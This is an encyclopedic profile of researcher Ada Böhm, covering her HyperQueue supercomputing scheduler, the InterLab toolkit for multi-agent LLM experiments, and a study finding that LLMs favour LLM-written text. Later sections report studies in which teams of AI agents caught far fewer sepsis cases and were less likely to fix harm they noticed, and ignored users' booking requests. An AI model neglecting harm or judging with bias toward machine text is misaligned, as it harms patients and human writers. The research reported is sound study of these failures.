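# Ada Böhm: research engineer in AI safety and supercomputing

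## Career, employers and public statements

Ada Böhm is a Czech computer scientist who has worked in supercomputing and in AI safety, the study of how to keep artificial intelligence from causing serious harm. She holds a PhD in computer science. She has been a research engineer in the Alignment of Complex Systems (ACS) research group at Charles University in Prague, which studies systems made up of humans and AIs. Research engineers build a group's software and experiments, and often co-author the results. She has also developed scheduling software for IT4Innovations, the Czech national supercomputing center in Ostrava. Such software decides when and on which machine each task runs.

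Most of this comes from two short speaker biographies, both titled *Ada Böhm*. One is from Meltingpot, a discussion forum in Ostrava where she spoke in 2024, and the other is from a series of talks that the Nordic IT company Tietoevry runs. Their wording is nearly identical, so they probably come from a single text, and the second adds little independent confirmation. Both name the same two employers and list her interests as AI safety, "computational ergonomics" and various programming projects.

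The Tietoevry version also mentions that she co-founded lern.cz, a company that helps clients apply machine learning (programs that find patterns in data instead of following hand-written rules). Neither text gives the company's founding date, its clients or her role in running it.

"Computational ergonomics" most likely means making powerful computing tools easy for people to work with. It is not the name of an established field, and neither biography defines it, but Böhm's software suggests this meaning. Beránek, Böhm and colleagues (2024) use the word "ergonomic" in the subtitle of *HyperQueue*, a paper on a program for running many small jobs on a supercomputer. They favor describing a large computation as a set of jobs with an order among them, because scientists can then think about their own problem instead of how the machines communicate. On her GitHub profile, Böhm calls the same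 program "user-friendly" before she calls it scalable.

On her GitHub page, Böhm describes herself in the first person and adds formal verification to her interests. Formal verification uses mathematics to prove that a program does what its designer intended. She works mostly in the programming languages Rust and Python.

Her list of software on that page has thirteen entries and leans heavily toward supercomputing. HyperQueue is first. The list also includes Rain, a framework for large computations that run across many machines; Estee, a simulator for testing scheduling methods; RSDS, a Rust rewrite of the server behind Dask, a widely used Python tool for parallel computing; and Aislinn, which checks programs whose parts exchange messages while they run. Only two entries involve language models. InterLab is software for experiments with several AI agents, and the other is a small cache for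 LangChain, a library for building programs around such models. The list is poor evidence of how much effort went into each item or how much of the code is hers, but it suggests that scheduling is a long-running interest and that her AI work is a smaller, separate line.

### IT4Innovations

A supercomputer consists of many separate computers, called nodes, on a fast shared network. *ATLAS usage of the Czech national HPC center* (Svatoš, Chudoba and Vokáč, 2024) describes supercomputers at the center in Ostrava, where ATLAS, a particle-physics experiment at the Large Hadron Collider, uses computing time. Anselm had 180 nodes with 16 processor cores each. Salomon had 576 nodes with 24 cores each, or nearly 14,000 cores in total. Barbora, in service since 2019, has 192 nodes with 36 cores each.

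Many groups of scientists want those cores at once, and their programs differ greatly in size and running time. Leaving a core idle while jobs wait in a queue wastes money. Böhm has worked for the center on scheduling software, which is meant to reduce that waste.

She has also co-authored papers from large European computing projects. The bibliography page *Ada Böhm* lists at least five publications between 2023 and 2025. They include a paper on a drug-discovery platform from the LIGATE project and an invited paper from MaX, a European center of excellence for materials design. Both concern "exascale" machines, which perform a billion billion operations a second. Such papers tend to have long author lists, and their titles and bylines don't show which part was hers.

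### The Alignment of Complex Systems group

ACS is part of Charles University's Center for Theoretical Studies. The fullest account of its aims is in *InterLab*, a post announcing the software of the same name. Böhm's colleague Tomáš Gavenčiak published it on 22 January 2024 on the AI Alignment Forum, a website for research on getting AI systems to do what people intend. The post also appears on Böhm's profile there, so it counts as a joint statement of its authors' views.

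The ACS authors object to the emphasis of much alignment research, which asks how to point one AI system at one well-specified goal. They think a good future depends on more than that, because people and AIs will form one complicated system, which could develop badly even if each AI did as its owner asked. This leads them to questions that are closer to political science than to engineering. They ask what should happen when individuals are at odds with one another or with their institutions, and how AIs can avoid making conflicts worse. They also ask how an institution would behave if machines did most of its thinking, and how a society changes once AIs deal with each other in places where people used to.

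The authors admit that some of this needs theory first, but they argue that experiments can start anyway, using large language models (LLMs), which are AI systems that have learned from large amounts of text to produce text in reply to a prompt. An LLM agent is an LLM that can take actions toward a goal, often over several steps. Researchers can put several agents in one setting and watch them bargain, cooperate or manipulate each other. The authors hope for tests that cover groups of AIs as well as single ones, and for a better understanding of how disputes get resolved when one side has more power or information. They also have practical tools in mind, such as aids for human negotiators.

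The program is based on an intuition that a group can be easier to predict than its members. The authors give the example of a city's transit system, where planners can model passenger flow quite well without knowing why any one person is travelling. They add that societies have built some institutions, such as markets and courts, partly so that outcomes would depend less on individuals' character.

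The intuition is reasonable, but the transit example makes it look stronger than it is. Passenger flows are predictable largely because thousands of people travel for unrelated reasons, so their quirks cancel out. A thousand agents running on the same model may share the same quirk, which would not cancel out. Only experiments can settle whether groups of LLM agents behave more like commuters or more like a crowd that all turns the same way. That is a reason to run them, though not quite the one the authors give.

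In the post, the authors warn against drawing too many conclusions from the AI systems of the time, since later ones may behave differently. They concede that experimental work on language models was hardly neglected, as it was already growing fast in industry and the social sciences. They argue that more such work is still worthwhile because alignment researchers have different hypotheses to test, but they grant that separating these from mainstream questions is not trivial.

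One of the experiments they propose shows why a group with such theoretical interests needs engineers. Two people give a bargaining problem to their AI assistants, which negotiate for them. The researchers want to know whether the assistants find deals that leave one side better off and neither worse off, and whether they find more such deals than humans would in limited time. They also ask whether training a model on human ratings of its answers makes it a better or worse negotiator, and how much it helps to tell an assistant to be aggressive. They also want to be able to tell a fair negotiation from a manipulative one.

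Experiments like this need a good deal of code before they can start. A program has to give each assistant its instructions and private information, carry messages between the two, recognize when they have reached a deal, and repeat the process with other models and prompts. It also has to save every exchange in searchable form. The experiments produce a great deal of text, and the authors remark that working out where a conversation went wrong can be a substantial task. In 2022, when ACS was new, it was already advertising for research engineers, alongside postdocs, students, technical writers and a project manager.

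Jan Kulveit co-founded the group and is its principal investigator. According to his biography from MATS, a training program for AI-safety researchers, he has a physics PhD from Charles University and was a research fellow at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, where he worked on AI alignment and existential risk. During the covid pandemic he co-founded a forecasting project and advised the World Health Organization and the Czech government, among others. His current interests include mathematical theories of cooperation, which closely fit the ACS agenda.

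Gavenčiak and Kulveit were the group's two leading figures in 2022. Gavenčiak's published software work overlaps more visibly with Böhm's than any other colleague's does. The citation notice in the public code repository for *InterLab*, the Alignment of Complex Systems Research Group's software, lists only Gavenčiak and Böhm as authors.

All three also co-wrote a paper testing whether language models favor text written by language models. It appeared as a preprint, *AI-AI Bias* (2024), and then in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, a leading general science journal, as *AI–AI bias* (Laurito, Davis and colleagues, 2025). The other three authors came from outside ACS. Walter Laurito, the first author, was at a computer-science research center in Karlsruhe, Peli Grietzer was at the Prague firm Arb Research, and Benjamin Davis listed a private address.

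### Chronology

The dated evidence for Böhm's work in both fields runs from 2023 to 2025.

| Date | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | InterLab names Böhm and Gavenčiak as its authors, with ACS as her affiliation | Alignment of Complex Systems Research Group |
| 2023 | Paper on the LIGATE drug-discovery platform | *Ada Böhm* |
| 22 January 2024 | Joint post announcing InterLab | Gavenčiak |
| 2024 | Paper on HyperQueue | Beránek and colleagues |
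| July 2024 | Preprint of the language-model experiment | *AI-AI Bias* |
| July 2024 | Speaker at the Melting Pot forum | Meltingpot |
| 2025 | Invited paper from the MaX center | *Ada Böhm* |
| 29 July 2025 | Journal version of the experiment, with ACS as her affiliation | Laurito and colleagues |

Her supercomputing and AI-safety work overlap throughout. In 2024 she had both a supercomputing paper and an AI-safety preprint, which supports the biographies' account that she held the two jobs at the same time.

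The July 2025 article is the latest dated evidence that she worked at ACS, but it is slightly weaker than it looks because the study already existed a year earlier and journal bylines can be out of date. Her GitHub profile and the speaker pages describe both jobs in the present tense, but the profile and the Tietoevry page are undated, so they don't show that she still holds either job. It is unclear how and when she joined each employer, and whether she still works for either.

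### Talks and statements in her own name

The Melting Pot forum takes place within Colours of Ostrava, a large music festival on the site of a former ironworks. The Brno University of Technology (VUT), which sent its own speakers, described it as an international discussion forum. Its main theme in 2024 was health, longevity and biohacking, but it also covered news from science, technology and artificial intelligence. The forum listed Böhm as a "Researcher in AI", for an audience of festival-goers more than specialists.

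Another Meltingpot session on AI, *Umělá inteligence a společnost* ("Artificial intelligence and society"), was a 45-minute discussion on 19 July 2024 about how people use and abuse generative AI. Its listed speakers were the computer scientists Anna Novotná and Kamil Matula, not Böhm.

Tietoevry lists Böhm as a past speaker in its iTalks series. The company presents the series as a place for practitioners, from software architects to students building things at home, and says past subjects include an automated chicken coop.

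Her talks at both venues are known only from these announcements, which give no titles or summaries. Her listed interests are so wide that she could easily have spoken about something other than AI safety or supercomputers.

No interview with her or essay signed by her alone has turned up. Her GitHub profile shows that she is interested in AI safety, but it contains no opinion on how dangerous AI is or what anyone should do about it. The arguments in the InterLab post come closest to such an opinion, and she shares those with her co-authors.

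## HyperQueue: running many small jobs on a supercomputer

HyperQueue is for scientists whose work consists of thousands or even millions of small computations. The fullest account of it is *Ergonomics and efficiency of workflows on HPC clusters* (2024), the doctoral thesis of Böhm's colleague Jakub Beránek, which explains the problem HyperQueue addresses, its design and how it was tested.

### Why small jobs are a problem

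People can rarely run a program on a supercomputer directly. They ask an allocation manager, usually Slurm or PBS, for a number of nodes and a length of time. After waiting in a queue, they get an allocation, which is the use of those machines for that time. An allocation suits a single large simulation that occupies the same nodes for hours or days.

A lot of scientific work consists of many short tasks. A drug-discovery project, for example, may have to prepare, score and simulate hundreds of thousands of molecules, in steps that take seconds or minutes. Researchers can describe such work as a task graph, which lists the tasks and shows which must wait for others. Beránek and colleagues argue that Slurm and PBS are poorly suited to large numbers of short tasks with dependencies.

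Requesting a separate allocation for every task adds overhead. Slurm can start at most a few hundred allocations a second, and on a crowded machine each one may take a few hundred milliseconds or more. Some of this overhead is unavoidable because the manager has to account for everyone's time, keep users apart and share the machine fairly. Centers therefore often let each user queue only a few hundred or a thousand allocations. Some also allocate only whole nodes, so a task that needs one core ties up every core on the node. *A Performance Analysis of Task Scheduling for UQ Workflows on HPC Systems* (2025), which covers studies that run a model many times on sampled inputs, adds that flooding a shared queue makes scheduling less efficient.

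Putting the whole graph into one allocation has the opposite problems. The work may not fit within the time limit, and large requests usually wait longer. The user also holds every node until the allocation ends, even when it has no work. If only the middle stage of a project needs graphics processors (GPUs), which are fast but expensive, they sit idle during the other stages.

Users can split the graph into medium-sized pieces by hand, but they must then merge the results and find and resubmit any tasks that failed. Slurm and PBS also offer "job arrays" for large batches of similar jobs, but these have only crude support for dependencies and don't suit tasks with different requirements.

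Beránek says all these difficulties arise because allocations require users to decide at the same time what to compute and where to compute it, before anything runs.

### How HyperQueue works

HyperQueue separates the two decisions. The user first starts a server, normally on a login node (the shared machine through which people access the supercomputer). The server runs outside any allocation, so it keeps its list of tasks when an allocation ends. The user then submits tasks by typing commands or, if some tasks depend on others, through a Python program or a structured text file.

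Next, the server requests allocations from Slurm or PBS. The user sets the terms, such as how long each allocation should last and how many requests may wait in the queue at once. Each allocation starts one or more workers. A worker is a program that usually manages one node. It reports the node's cores, memory and GPUs to the server, then runs the tasks the server sends.

The server sends out a task once the tasks it depends on have finished and a worker has room for it. If one worker runs short of tasks while another has a backlog, the server moves waiting tasks to the first, even when the two workers are in different allocations. Workers that stay idle for a few minutes shut down so that they don't keep using up the user's computing time.

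Allocations often end while tasks are still running. The server then restarts those tasks from scratch on other workers. To avoid this, users can state the minimum time a task needs, and the server won't send it to a worker with less time left. The server can also keep a journal on disk so that it can recover if it crashes.

For example, a scientist might have 10,000 independent tasks that each need one core for one minute. If HyperQueue obtains four nodes with 128 cores each, it can run 512 tasks at a time and finish in about 20 minutes, not counting time in the queue. Slurm has to handle only four allocations instead of 10,000. If the center grants only whole nodes, one allocation per task would use 10,000 node-minutes, while HyperQueue uses about 80.

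The earlier programs Balsam and Dask can also request allocations automatically and fill them with general-purpose workers. Beránek bases his case for HyperQueue on its combination of features. It is a single file of about 15 MiB, needs no database or help from an administrator, and lets users describe in unusual detail what each task needs.

### Asking for cores and GPUs

By default a task gets one core. Users can ask for more cores, for memory or GPUs, or for resources they define themselves. They can also ask for a fraction of a resource. IT4Innovations' *Overview* gives the example of half a GPU, which lets two tasks share one device. The server always takes the fraction from a single GPU and specifies which one the task should use.

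Sharing helps when a task is too small to keep a powerful GPU busy. Beránek trained 20 small neural networks on two Nvidia A100 GPUs. The job took more than 380 seconds with one network at a time on each GPU, about 200 seconds with two, and 164 seconds with four. Running ten per GPU brought almost no further gain. HyperQueue tracks how much of each GPU has been allocated but doesn't enforce the limits. A task allocated half a GPU can still use all of it, so users have to estimate their needs correctly.

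A task can also list alternative sets of resources in order of preference, and the server uses the first one that a worker can supply. IT4Innovations' *Changelog*, the program's release notes, gives the example of a node with 16 cores and four GPUs, running tasks that each need either one core and one GPU or four cores. Four tasks run on the GPUs and three more on the remaining 12 cores, so the node runs seven tasks at once instead of the four it could run if every task needed a GPU.

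Beránek tested this with 300 simulated tasks that ran 20, 50 or 100 times faster on a GPU than on a CPU core. Each time, letting the server choose was faster than using GPUs alone, and it matched or beat the best of three fixed splits. The tasks only slept for a set time, so the test shows that the server assigns tasks sensibly but doesn't measure how much a real project would gain.

### Böhm's part and the earlier scheduling work

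Böhm is the second of five authors, after Beránek, on the 2024 paper about HyperQueue in the journal *SoftwareX*. In his doctoral thesis, Beránek writes that he and Böhm are HyperQueue's main contributors and contributed equally, though others also wrote code. He names himself as the only author of the part that requests allocations automatically, and he designed and ran all the experiments. Böhm's share is therefore in the rest of the program, which Beránek doesn't divide further. Doctoral candidates have good reason to stress their own contributions, so his giving her equal credit is fairly strong evidence that she contributed equally.

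In his acknowledgments he thanks several co-authors but is "especially grateful" to Böhm for her "mentorship" and for always being ready to give research and technical guidance. His formal supervisor was Jan Martinovič.

His publication list shows that the two had published together since 2018 and had studied scheduling before they built HyperQueue. They presented Estee, their scheduling simulator, with Vojtěch Cima in 2019, and in 2022 the three published a comparison of scheduling methods using the simulator. Böhm was the first author of a 2020 paper with Beránek on Dask and the first of eight authors on a 2021 conference poster about HyperQueue.

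HyperQueue reuses the scheduler and parts of the server from RSDS, Böhm and Beránek's replacement for Dask's Python server. They found that Dask lost more time to overhead in its server than to poor scheduling decisions. Even a scheduler that assigned tasks at random did reasonably well in some cases. RSDS cut the overhead per task about 34-fold in one benchmark, although the gain was much smaller in some others. Dask's maintainers did not switch to RSDS, but they adopted some of its ideas.

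### Measurements

Beránek tested version 0.18 on Karolina, an IT4Innovations supercomputer whose ordinary nodes have 128 cores each. Many of the tests used tasks that slept for a fixed time, which isolates HyperQueue's own overhead but leaves out much of what slows real programs down.

The load on the login node matters because many people share it, and some centers shut down programs that use too many of its resources. In the hardest test, the server scheduled 200,000 tasks within one minute across 12 workers with 1,536 cores in total. It used less than five seconds of processor time and about 120 MiB of memory.

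HyperQueue also added little delay. For tasks of a tenth of a second or longer, on up to four nodes, the total time stayed within 5% of the theoretical minimum. On 64 nodes, 100,000 one-second tasks finished 59 times faster than on one node. With 10,000 tasks, the run was only about 39 times faster, because there was barely one task for each of the 8,192 cores. He ran each of these larger tests only once.

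HyperQueue encrypts its messages because other users of the login node might otherwise be able to read them. To measure how much this slows it down, Beránek had four workers mark tasks as finished without running them. With 100,000 such tasks, encryption roughly doubled the total time. When each task ran even the shortest possible command, the difference was not noticeable.

The results for output were more mixed. Tasks normally write their text output to separate files, and hundreds of thousands of small files can slow down a shared file system or exceed a user's quota. Version 0.18 could instead stream the output to the server, which wrote it to a single file. On Karolina's slower file system, streaming was 48 times faster than writing separate files. On the faster one, it roughly halved the total time when each task produced 10 KiB of output, but it was slower than separate files when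 each produced 100 KiB. Streaming to a single file doesn't benefit from the faster file system's ability to write many files in parallel.

HyperQueue began within LIGATE, a European drug-discovery project, which used it to run about 800,000 tasks containing more than 6.5 million molecular simulations. This work used 240,000 GPU-hours on the LUMI supercomputer and 2 million core-hours on another, MeluXina. When tasks failed because an allocation ended or a machine was unstable, HyperQueue reran them automatically.

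The other project processes ATLAS particle-physics simulations at IT4Innovations. The physicists' system kept reaching the limit on allocations. A single simulation also left many of the 128 cores on a Karolina node idle, and Slurm there allocated only whole nodes. With HyperQueue, they run four 32-core simulations on each node, and Beránek reports that average processor use rose from 70% to 90%. They could have written their own script to pack four simulations into an allocation, but HyperQueue solved both problems.

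### Limits and later versions

HyperQueue's main limitation, according to Beránek, is that tasks cannot pass data directly to one another. A task has to save its results to the file system, and any task that needs them has to read them back. This is slow and awkward for work that exchanges many intermediate results. RSDS could already transfer data between workers, but HyperQueue did not yet give its users a way to do this.

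Version 0.23, from mid-2025, added direct transfers as an experimental feature, with a warning that the way users call them might change. IT4Innovations does not announce a stable form of the feature in the release notes up to version 0.25.1, from early 2026. The *HyperQueue Python API* page on PyPI, the standard index of Python packages, lists a newer version, 0.26.0.

Other changes affect the thesis's results. Version 0.20 replaced the output streaming that Beránek measured. Workers now write the output themselves, in parallel, to a few files, so the 48-fold gain and the slowdown may not apply to current versions. Since version 0.22, users can turn off encryption, an option IT4Innovations intends mainly for testing.

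Version 0.23 also included a rewrite of the code that requests allocations. The old code handled each of a user's allocation queues separately, so it requested too many machines. The new code handles all the queues together and uses the scheduler's information about how much work is waiting. Version 0.25 improved scheduling for tasks with priorities or alternative resource requests.

### Use at other computing centers

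Several centers outside the Czech Republic now offer HyperQueue to their users. CSC, the Finnish national center, recommends it for running large numbers of small tasks. The Swiss center CSCS recommends it in place of GREASY, which it no longer supports. In Sweden, Chalmers University of Technology provides it on its Alvis cluster. MaX, the European materials-science center, presents it as a layer between Slurm or PBS and the programs that organize a project's calculations. The centers' pages don't list user numbers, but a recommendation is better evidence that people use HyperQueue than a download count, because a center usually has to help people with the tools it recommends.

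CSC and CSCS describe a simpler arrangement than the one in the thesis. Their users request one large allocation themselves and run HyperQueue inside it. This reduces the load on the queue and packs small tasks well, but HyperQueue then doesn't request allocations automatically or balance work across them. Chalmers first gives its users a similar example, then explains that they can run the server separately and let it request machines.

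CSC lists HyperQueue 0.25.1 on its Roihu supercomputer but 0.18.0 on LUMI. Beránek tested version 0.18.0, so the thesis's measurements still apply to the software that LUMI's users get, including the old output streaming.

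## InterLab: software for experiments with several AI agents

InterLab is a Python toolkit for building, running and inspecting experiments in which several LLM agents interact. ACS started it in 2023 and used it for its own research. According to an early description of the project, *InterLab*, the developers planned to announce it that August and asked users not to spread the word before then. They announced it in January 2024, after redesigning much of the code for version 0.4.

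ACS wanted to run experiments with several AI agents for the same general reasons it studied groups of AIs, including the hope that a group is easier to predict than its members. Tools for building LLM agents already existed, and InterLab's developers concede that most of its features are relatively easy to write and that other people had already built some of them. They made new software because they wanted one sensible structure for an experiment from start to finish, which several researchers could share. Most frameworks at the time were for building products, whereas InterLab put more emphasis on working out what the agents had done and why.

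### The parts of an experiment

Each participant in an experiment is an actor, which can be an LLM that answers straight away, an LLM that reasons in writing before it acts, or a person. People take part through a web page that InterLab generates from a description of the required input. A researcher can therefore play one side of a negotiation without writing an interface, which helps with debugging.

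The actors interact in an environment, which holds the current state and the rules for changing it. The design follows a standard mathematical model, the partially observable Markov decision process. At each step, an actor receives an observation, which may reveal only part of the state, and chooses an action. The rules then determine the next state from the current state and the action. When several actors have different goals and information, this becomes a game in the sense of game theory. ACS is interested in hidden information because it wants to study manipulation when one side knows more than the other.

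LLMs accept only a limited amount of text at once, so InterLab has two kinds of memory for long exchanges that may not fit. One replaces older messages with summaries. The other represents the meaning of each message as a list of numbers, called an embedding, and uses the embeddings to find the messages most relevant to the current step. Either kind can lose something important, and the developers planned to test how well actors recall what they need in longer interactions.

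InterLab can ask a model for typed data, meaning a reply with fixed fields, such as a number for the price in a negotiation and true or false for whether the actor accepts. A researcher who runs 500 negotiations then doesn't have to pick the price out of each one by hand. InterLab can generate an example of the format for the model, check the reply, and ask again if it doesn't fit.

Asking for a fixed format could change the results, because a model might bargain differently when it has to fill in a form. The developers list this as an open question in the roadmap for version 0.4.0, on the package page *InterLab*. If the effect was real, they proposed to ask for an answer in ordinary prose first and then extract the data with a second request. That would roughly double the number of requests, but it is a sensible precaution in a study of the agents' behavior.

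A package called treetrace logs each experiment as a nested trace, from the overall steps down to each call to a language model. Researchers can look through the trace in a browser while the experiment is running. The logging code was part of InterLab's core until version 0.4.0, when the developers moved it into an independent module, according to the release notes in Ecosyste.ms' *Recent Releases of interlab*. A separate collection, interlab_zoo, holds ready-made actors, scenarios and memory systems that are useful but too specialized for the core.

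### The car-sale negotiation

The developers recommend starting with a notebook that simulates a simple negotiation over a car. A notebook is a document that mixes code, explanations and results, and users run the code piece by piece. Users can open this one on their own computer or in Google's Colab service. They also need a key from an LLM provider such as OpenAI, which usually charges for each request.

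A simulated car sale built from InterLab's parts works roughly as follows. The buyer and seller are two actors, and the sale is the environment. The researcher writes instructions for each side, which can include private facts such as the lowest price the seller would take. The environment gives the first actor its view of the situation and prompts it for a move. The actor's memory supplies the conversation so far, and the model replies with, say, a message and an offer. The environment records the offer, passes it to the other actor and prompts that actor to respond. This continues until the two agree or reach a limit the researcher has set.

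The researcher then opens the trace. The top level covers the whole negotiation, and lower levels contain the individual turns and the exact text sent to and from the model. If the buyer agrees to pay far too much, the buyer's model may have bargained badly, but a summary might also have left out an earlier offer, or the program might have misread a price. These explanations have very different consequences for a study of AI negotiators, and the researcher can't tell them apart from the final price alone.

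One sale proves little, since LLMs can give different replies to the same prompt. InterLab also works with tools for running experiments in batches, so a researcher can repeat the sale with other models and instructions.

### What was built and what was planned

Version 0.4 included all the parts described above. It also let researchers copy and save the state of an environment, which makes counterfactual experiments possible. A researcher can return to, say, the third round of the car sale, change one sentence and check whether the price changes. The developers still planned to add better tools for exploring many such branches, and an actor that could use the branches to search for its most effective reply. They connected this actor to research on manipulation.

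Other plans were further from completion. The developers hoped to turn scenarios into evaluations, which are standard tests of what a model does, and to add "meta-scenarios", in which some agents watch others and try to detect manipulation. A preliminary design for specifying which actions and tools an actor may use was not included in version 0.4. Simple games such as the prisoner's dilemma were a lower priority, partly because they leave out much of what language adds and partly because the LLMs of the time seemed poor at strategy.

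The authors also proposed experiments for other people to run. In one, a group of agents would take sides in a human disagreement and look for the points it depends on. In another, a model that received a borderline request would deliberate before deciding whether to help, instead of relying on habits from its training.

The last release, 0.4.1, mainly updated the documentation, the example notebooks and the packages that InterLab depends on. It contained none of the planned tools.

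### Authorship and use

There is good evidence that Böhm is one of InterLab's two main authors. Her GitHub profile (spirali, 2024) lists InterLab among the projects where she is "main author/co-author", which supports the project's citation notice.

The announcement is on her forum profile, but its text doesn't mention her. She isn't among the five people thanked for feedback and help with designing and developing InterLab, which makes sense if she was an author.

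None of this shows how she and Gavenčiak divided the work. One clue is that in June 2024 she started NiceTrace, a separate tracing tool that closely resembles treetrace. Ecosyste.ms' *NiceTrace* (2024) describes it as a Python module that saves nested traces as plain files and displays them in a browser, and recommends it particularly for LLM experiments. She may have written much of treetrace, or she may only have used it and wanted something better.

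InterLab doesn't seem to have attracted many outside users, though the available measures are crude. The repository listing *InterLab* shows 20 stars (users' bookmarks), 3 forks (copies that others can modify) and 54 downloads a month as of about late 2025. It shows no other packages that depend on InterLab. In the mid-2026 copy of the listing, the last code change was more than a year old.

In October 2026 the package page, *InterLab*, still offered version 0.4.1 and described it as an open beta under active development, although development was clearly no longer active. InterLab relies on versions of other packages from around the start of 2024, so anyone using it with current models would probably have to update it first.

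### Later research on the same questions

Two studies from autumn 2026 used other software to address questions close to ACS's. One of ACS's questions was about institutions run largely by AIs. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) examined a small version of this question by testing whether a team of AI agents is as careful as one agent doing the same job alone.

In one task, the agents wrote a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The instructions were to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient, but no program could do both. The test had 100 patients, 28 of them with sepsis, so catching 95% meant treating at least 27 people at $4,000 each. Discharging the other 73 would cost $500 each, bringing the average to at least $1,445. The agents had to decide how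 many missed cases to accept to save money.

Each team had one manager and eight programmers, all running on the same Claude model from Anthropic. With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, the share of sepsis cases caught was about 59 percentage points lower for teams than for a single agent. With the two least capable models, the gap was about 5 points or less. On a second task, recommending news articles while avoiding misinformation, the gap was smallest with Mythos Preview, at 3 points, and ranged from 12 to 17 points with the other models.

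Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility. The programmers kept to their own parts, so teams tested the whole program less often and were less likely to fix harm they noticed. After the researchers accounted for testing, noticing and fixing, the single agent's average advantage fell from 24 points to 4.

That is fairly strong evidence, but another LLM judged from the transcripts whether agents had done these things. The researchers told it how each run had ended, which could have biased its judgments. It had to support them with quotations, which reduces that risk but doesn't remove it. On the news task, the results consistently supported the same explanation for only one model.

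The most reliable remedy was to make one programmer responsible for the whole system's safety, with permission to change anyone's code, and to have the manager write down the safety requirements. Group chats and peer reviews didn't reliably help the teams.

The agents in the car sale represent different people. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) studies this kind of situation in 77 scenarios where users' requests compete for something shared, such as a computing budget, a clinic's calendar or a group booking. It compares a single coordinator that serves everyone with teams in which each user has a separate agent.

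Teams did worse in all four settings. When agents shared a computing budget, teams running on Claude Opus 5 achieved 30% of the best possible result, compared with 64% for the coordinator. Agents in larger teams were also less active. Among agents running on Claude Sonnet 5, the share that did anything fell from 66% in teams of four to 10% in teams of sixteen.

Letting agents message each other did not reliably improve results. In the clinic, agents had to fit urgent patients into a full calendar and rebook the people they displaced. Opus 5 teams succeeded in 81% of cases when the agents couldn't message each other and in 69.5% when they could. Both kinds of team could read shared patient notes.

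For group bookings, the problem was often timing. The agent that placed the order had nearly always been sent a user's particular request, but it had read the message before ordering in only 47–67% of cases, depending on the model. The researchers reran failed Opus 5 episodes with and without a rule that blocked checkout until the agent had read its messages. The request was honored in 73% of reruns with the rule and 45.5% without it.

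The published version of InterLab is not well suited to finding failures like this, because actors move only when the program prompts them. Its developers had listed, as an idea for the future, actors that decide for themselves when to act. Srinivasan and colleagues wrote their own program, magelab, in which agents work at the same time and wake up when a task or message arrives. Paliskara and colleagues ran their computing-budget scenarios in Inspect, an evaluation framework from the UK AI Security Institute, and note that no standard software yet exists for systems where agents serve different users.

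The results give only limited support to ACS's hope that groups are easier to predict than individuals. Tests of a single agent predicted a team's behavior poorly, which is a good reason to study teams directly. But the teams weren't easy to predict either, since the same model could have the largest gap on one task and the smallest on another.

Agents running on the same model also shared habits, unlike the commuters in ACS's transit example. When Opus 5 agents in the clinic failed to book an urgent patient in time, they often chose a later day instead of moving a routine appointment. Sonnet 5 agents more often offered a place on the waitlist, self-care advice or the emergency department.

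Some of these habits were easy to change. Three extra instructions, including a rule against sending urgent patients elsewhere, raised the Opus 5 teams' success in the clinic from 70.5% to 95.3%. This fits ACS's warning against drawing broad conclusions from current AI systems. Neither study compared AI negotiators with human ones, so they don't answer ACS's question about whether AI assistants can find deals that people would miss.

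## An experiment on whether language models favor text by language models

Böhm's most prominent AI research is an experiment on whether LLMs prefer items described by LLMs to items described by people. In *AI-AI Bias*, she and her five co-authors found that LLMs tended to pick the item with the LLM-written description, and usually did so more often than human judges. They call this AI–AI bias, and worry that if LLMs make or guide decisions about purchases and academic papers, people who write without an LLM's help will lose out.

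### Design

The design comes from research on discrimination in hiring. In a Swedish experiment, researchers sent employers matching job applications under Swedish-sounding and Arab-sounding names, so that only the name could explain a difference in replies. Böhm and her co-authors kept the item the same and varied who had described it. They didn't tell the models who had written each text, so the models could judge only by the writing.

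The experiment used 109 products from an online shop, 100 scientific papers and 250 films. The human texts were the shop's descriptions, the papers' abstracts and plot summaries from Wikipedia. For the products, GPT-4 first reduced each human description to a plain list of features, and the LLMs wrote from that list. For the papers, the LLMs worked from the full text without its abstract, with instructions to match the length of the human abstract because they otherwise wrote two to three times as much.

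For the films, the LLMs got only the title and year and had to rely on what they had learned in training. The two summaries of a film could therefore differ in content as well as style, which makes it harder to attribute a preference to style.

GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 3.1 70B, Mixtral 8x22B and Qwen2.5 72B each wrote texts and chose between pairs of texts. The prompts imitated real requests, such as recommending a product to a client or picking one paper for a literature review. Each model chose from every pair twice, with the order reversed the second time.

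Each choice used the two-request method from InterLab's roadmap. The model answered in prose, and InterLab then helped extract the number of the chosen item. The researchers excluded answers without a clear choice, which were 44 of 220 when GPT-3.5 chose between products.

LLM text might be better, in which case people should prefer it too. To check, the researchers had 13 research assistants, six for each type of item, choose between human and LLM texts without knowing which was which. They measured AI–AI bias as the amount by which LLMs' preference for LLM text exceeded people's.

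### Results

The assistants judged only texts by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The table gives the share of choices that went to the LLM-described item.

| Writer of the LLM text | Item | Choices by LLMs | Choices by people | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Products | 89% | 36% | 53 |
| GPT-4 | Papers | 78% | 61% | 17 |
| GPT-4 | Films | 70% | 58% | 12 |
| GPT-3.5 | Products | 66% | 29% | 37 |
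| GPT-3.5 | Papers | 60% | 49% | 11 |
| GPT-3.5 | Films | 56% | 57% | −1 |

People clearly preferred the shop's own product descriptions, while LLMs preferred the LLM-written ones. For papers and films, both people and LLMs preferred GPT-4's texts, but people's preference was weaker. There was no such difference for GPT-3.5's film summaries.

*A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (Żatuchin, 2026) recalculated the LLMs' results from the study's public data and matched the published figures for all 75 combinations of writer, chooser and item type. It also found two problems. Every run used 93 papers, not 100, and GPT-3.5 was inconsistent when choosing between film summaries, picking GPT-4's between 54% and 70% of the time across three runs of the same test. The main result holds despite both problems, but a recalculation can't rule out a flaw in the experiment itself.

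### First-item bias

LLMs often pick whichever option comes first. In the tests with GPT-4's texts, Llama picked the first option in 73% of its product choices, and GPT-4 picked it in 73% of its film choices. Showing each pair in both orders keeps this tendency from favoring either author, but it also pulls the result toward 50%.

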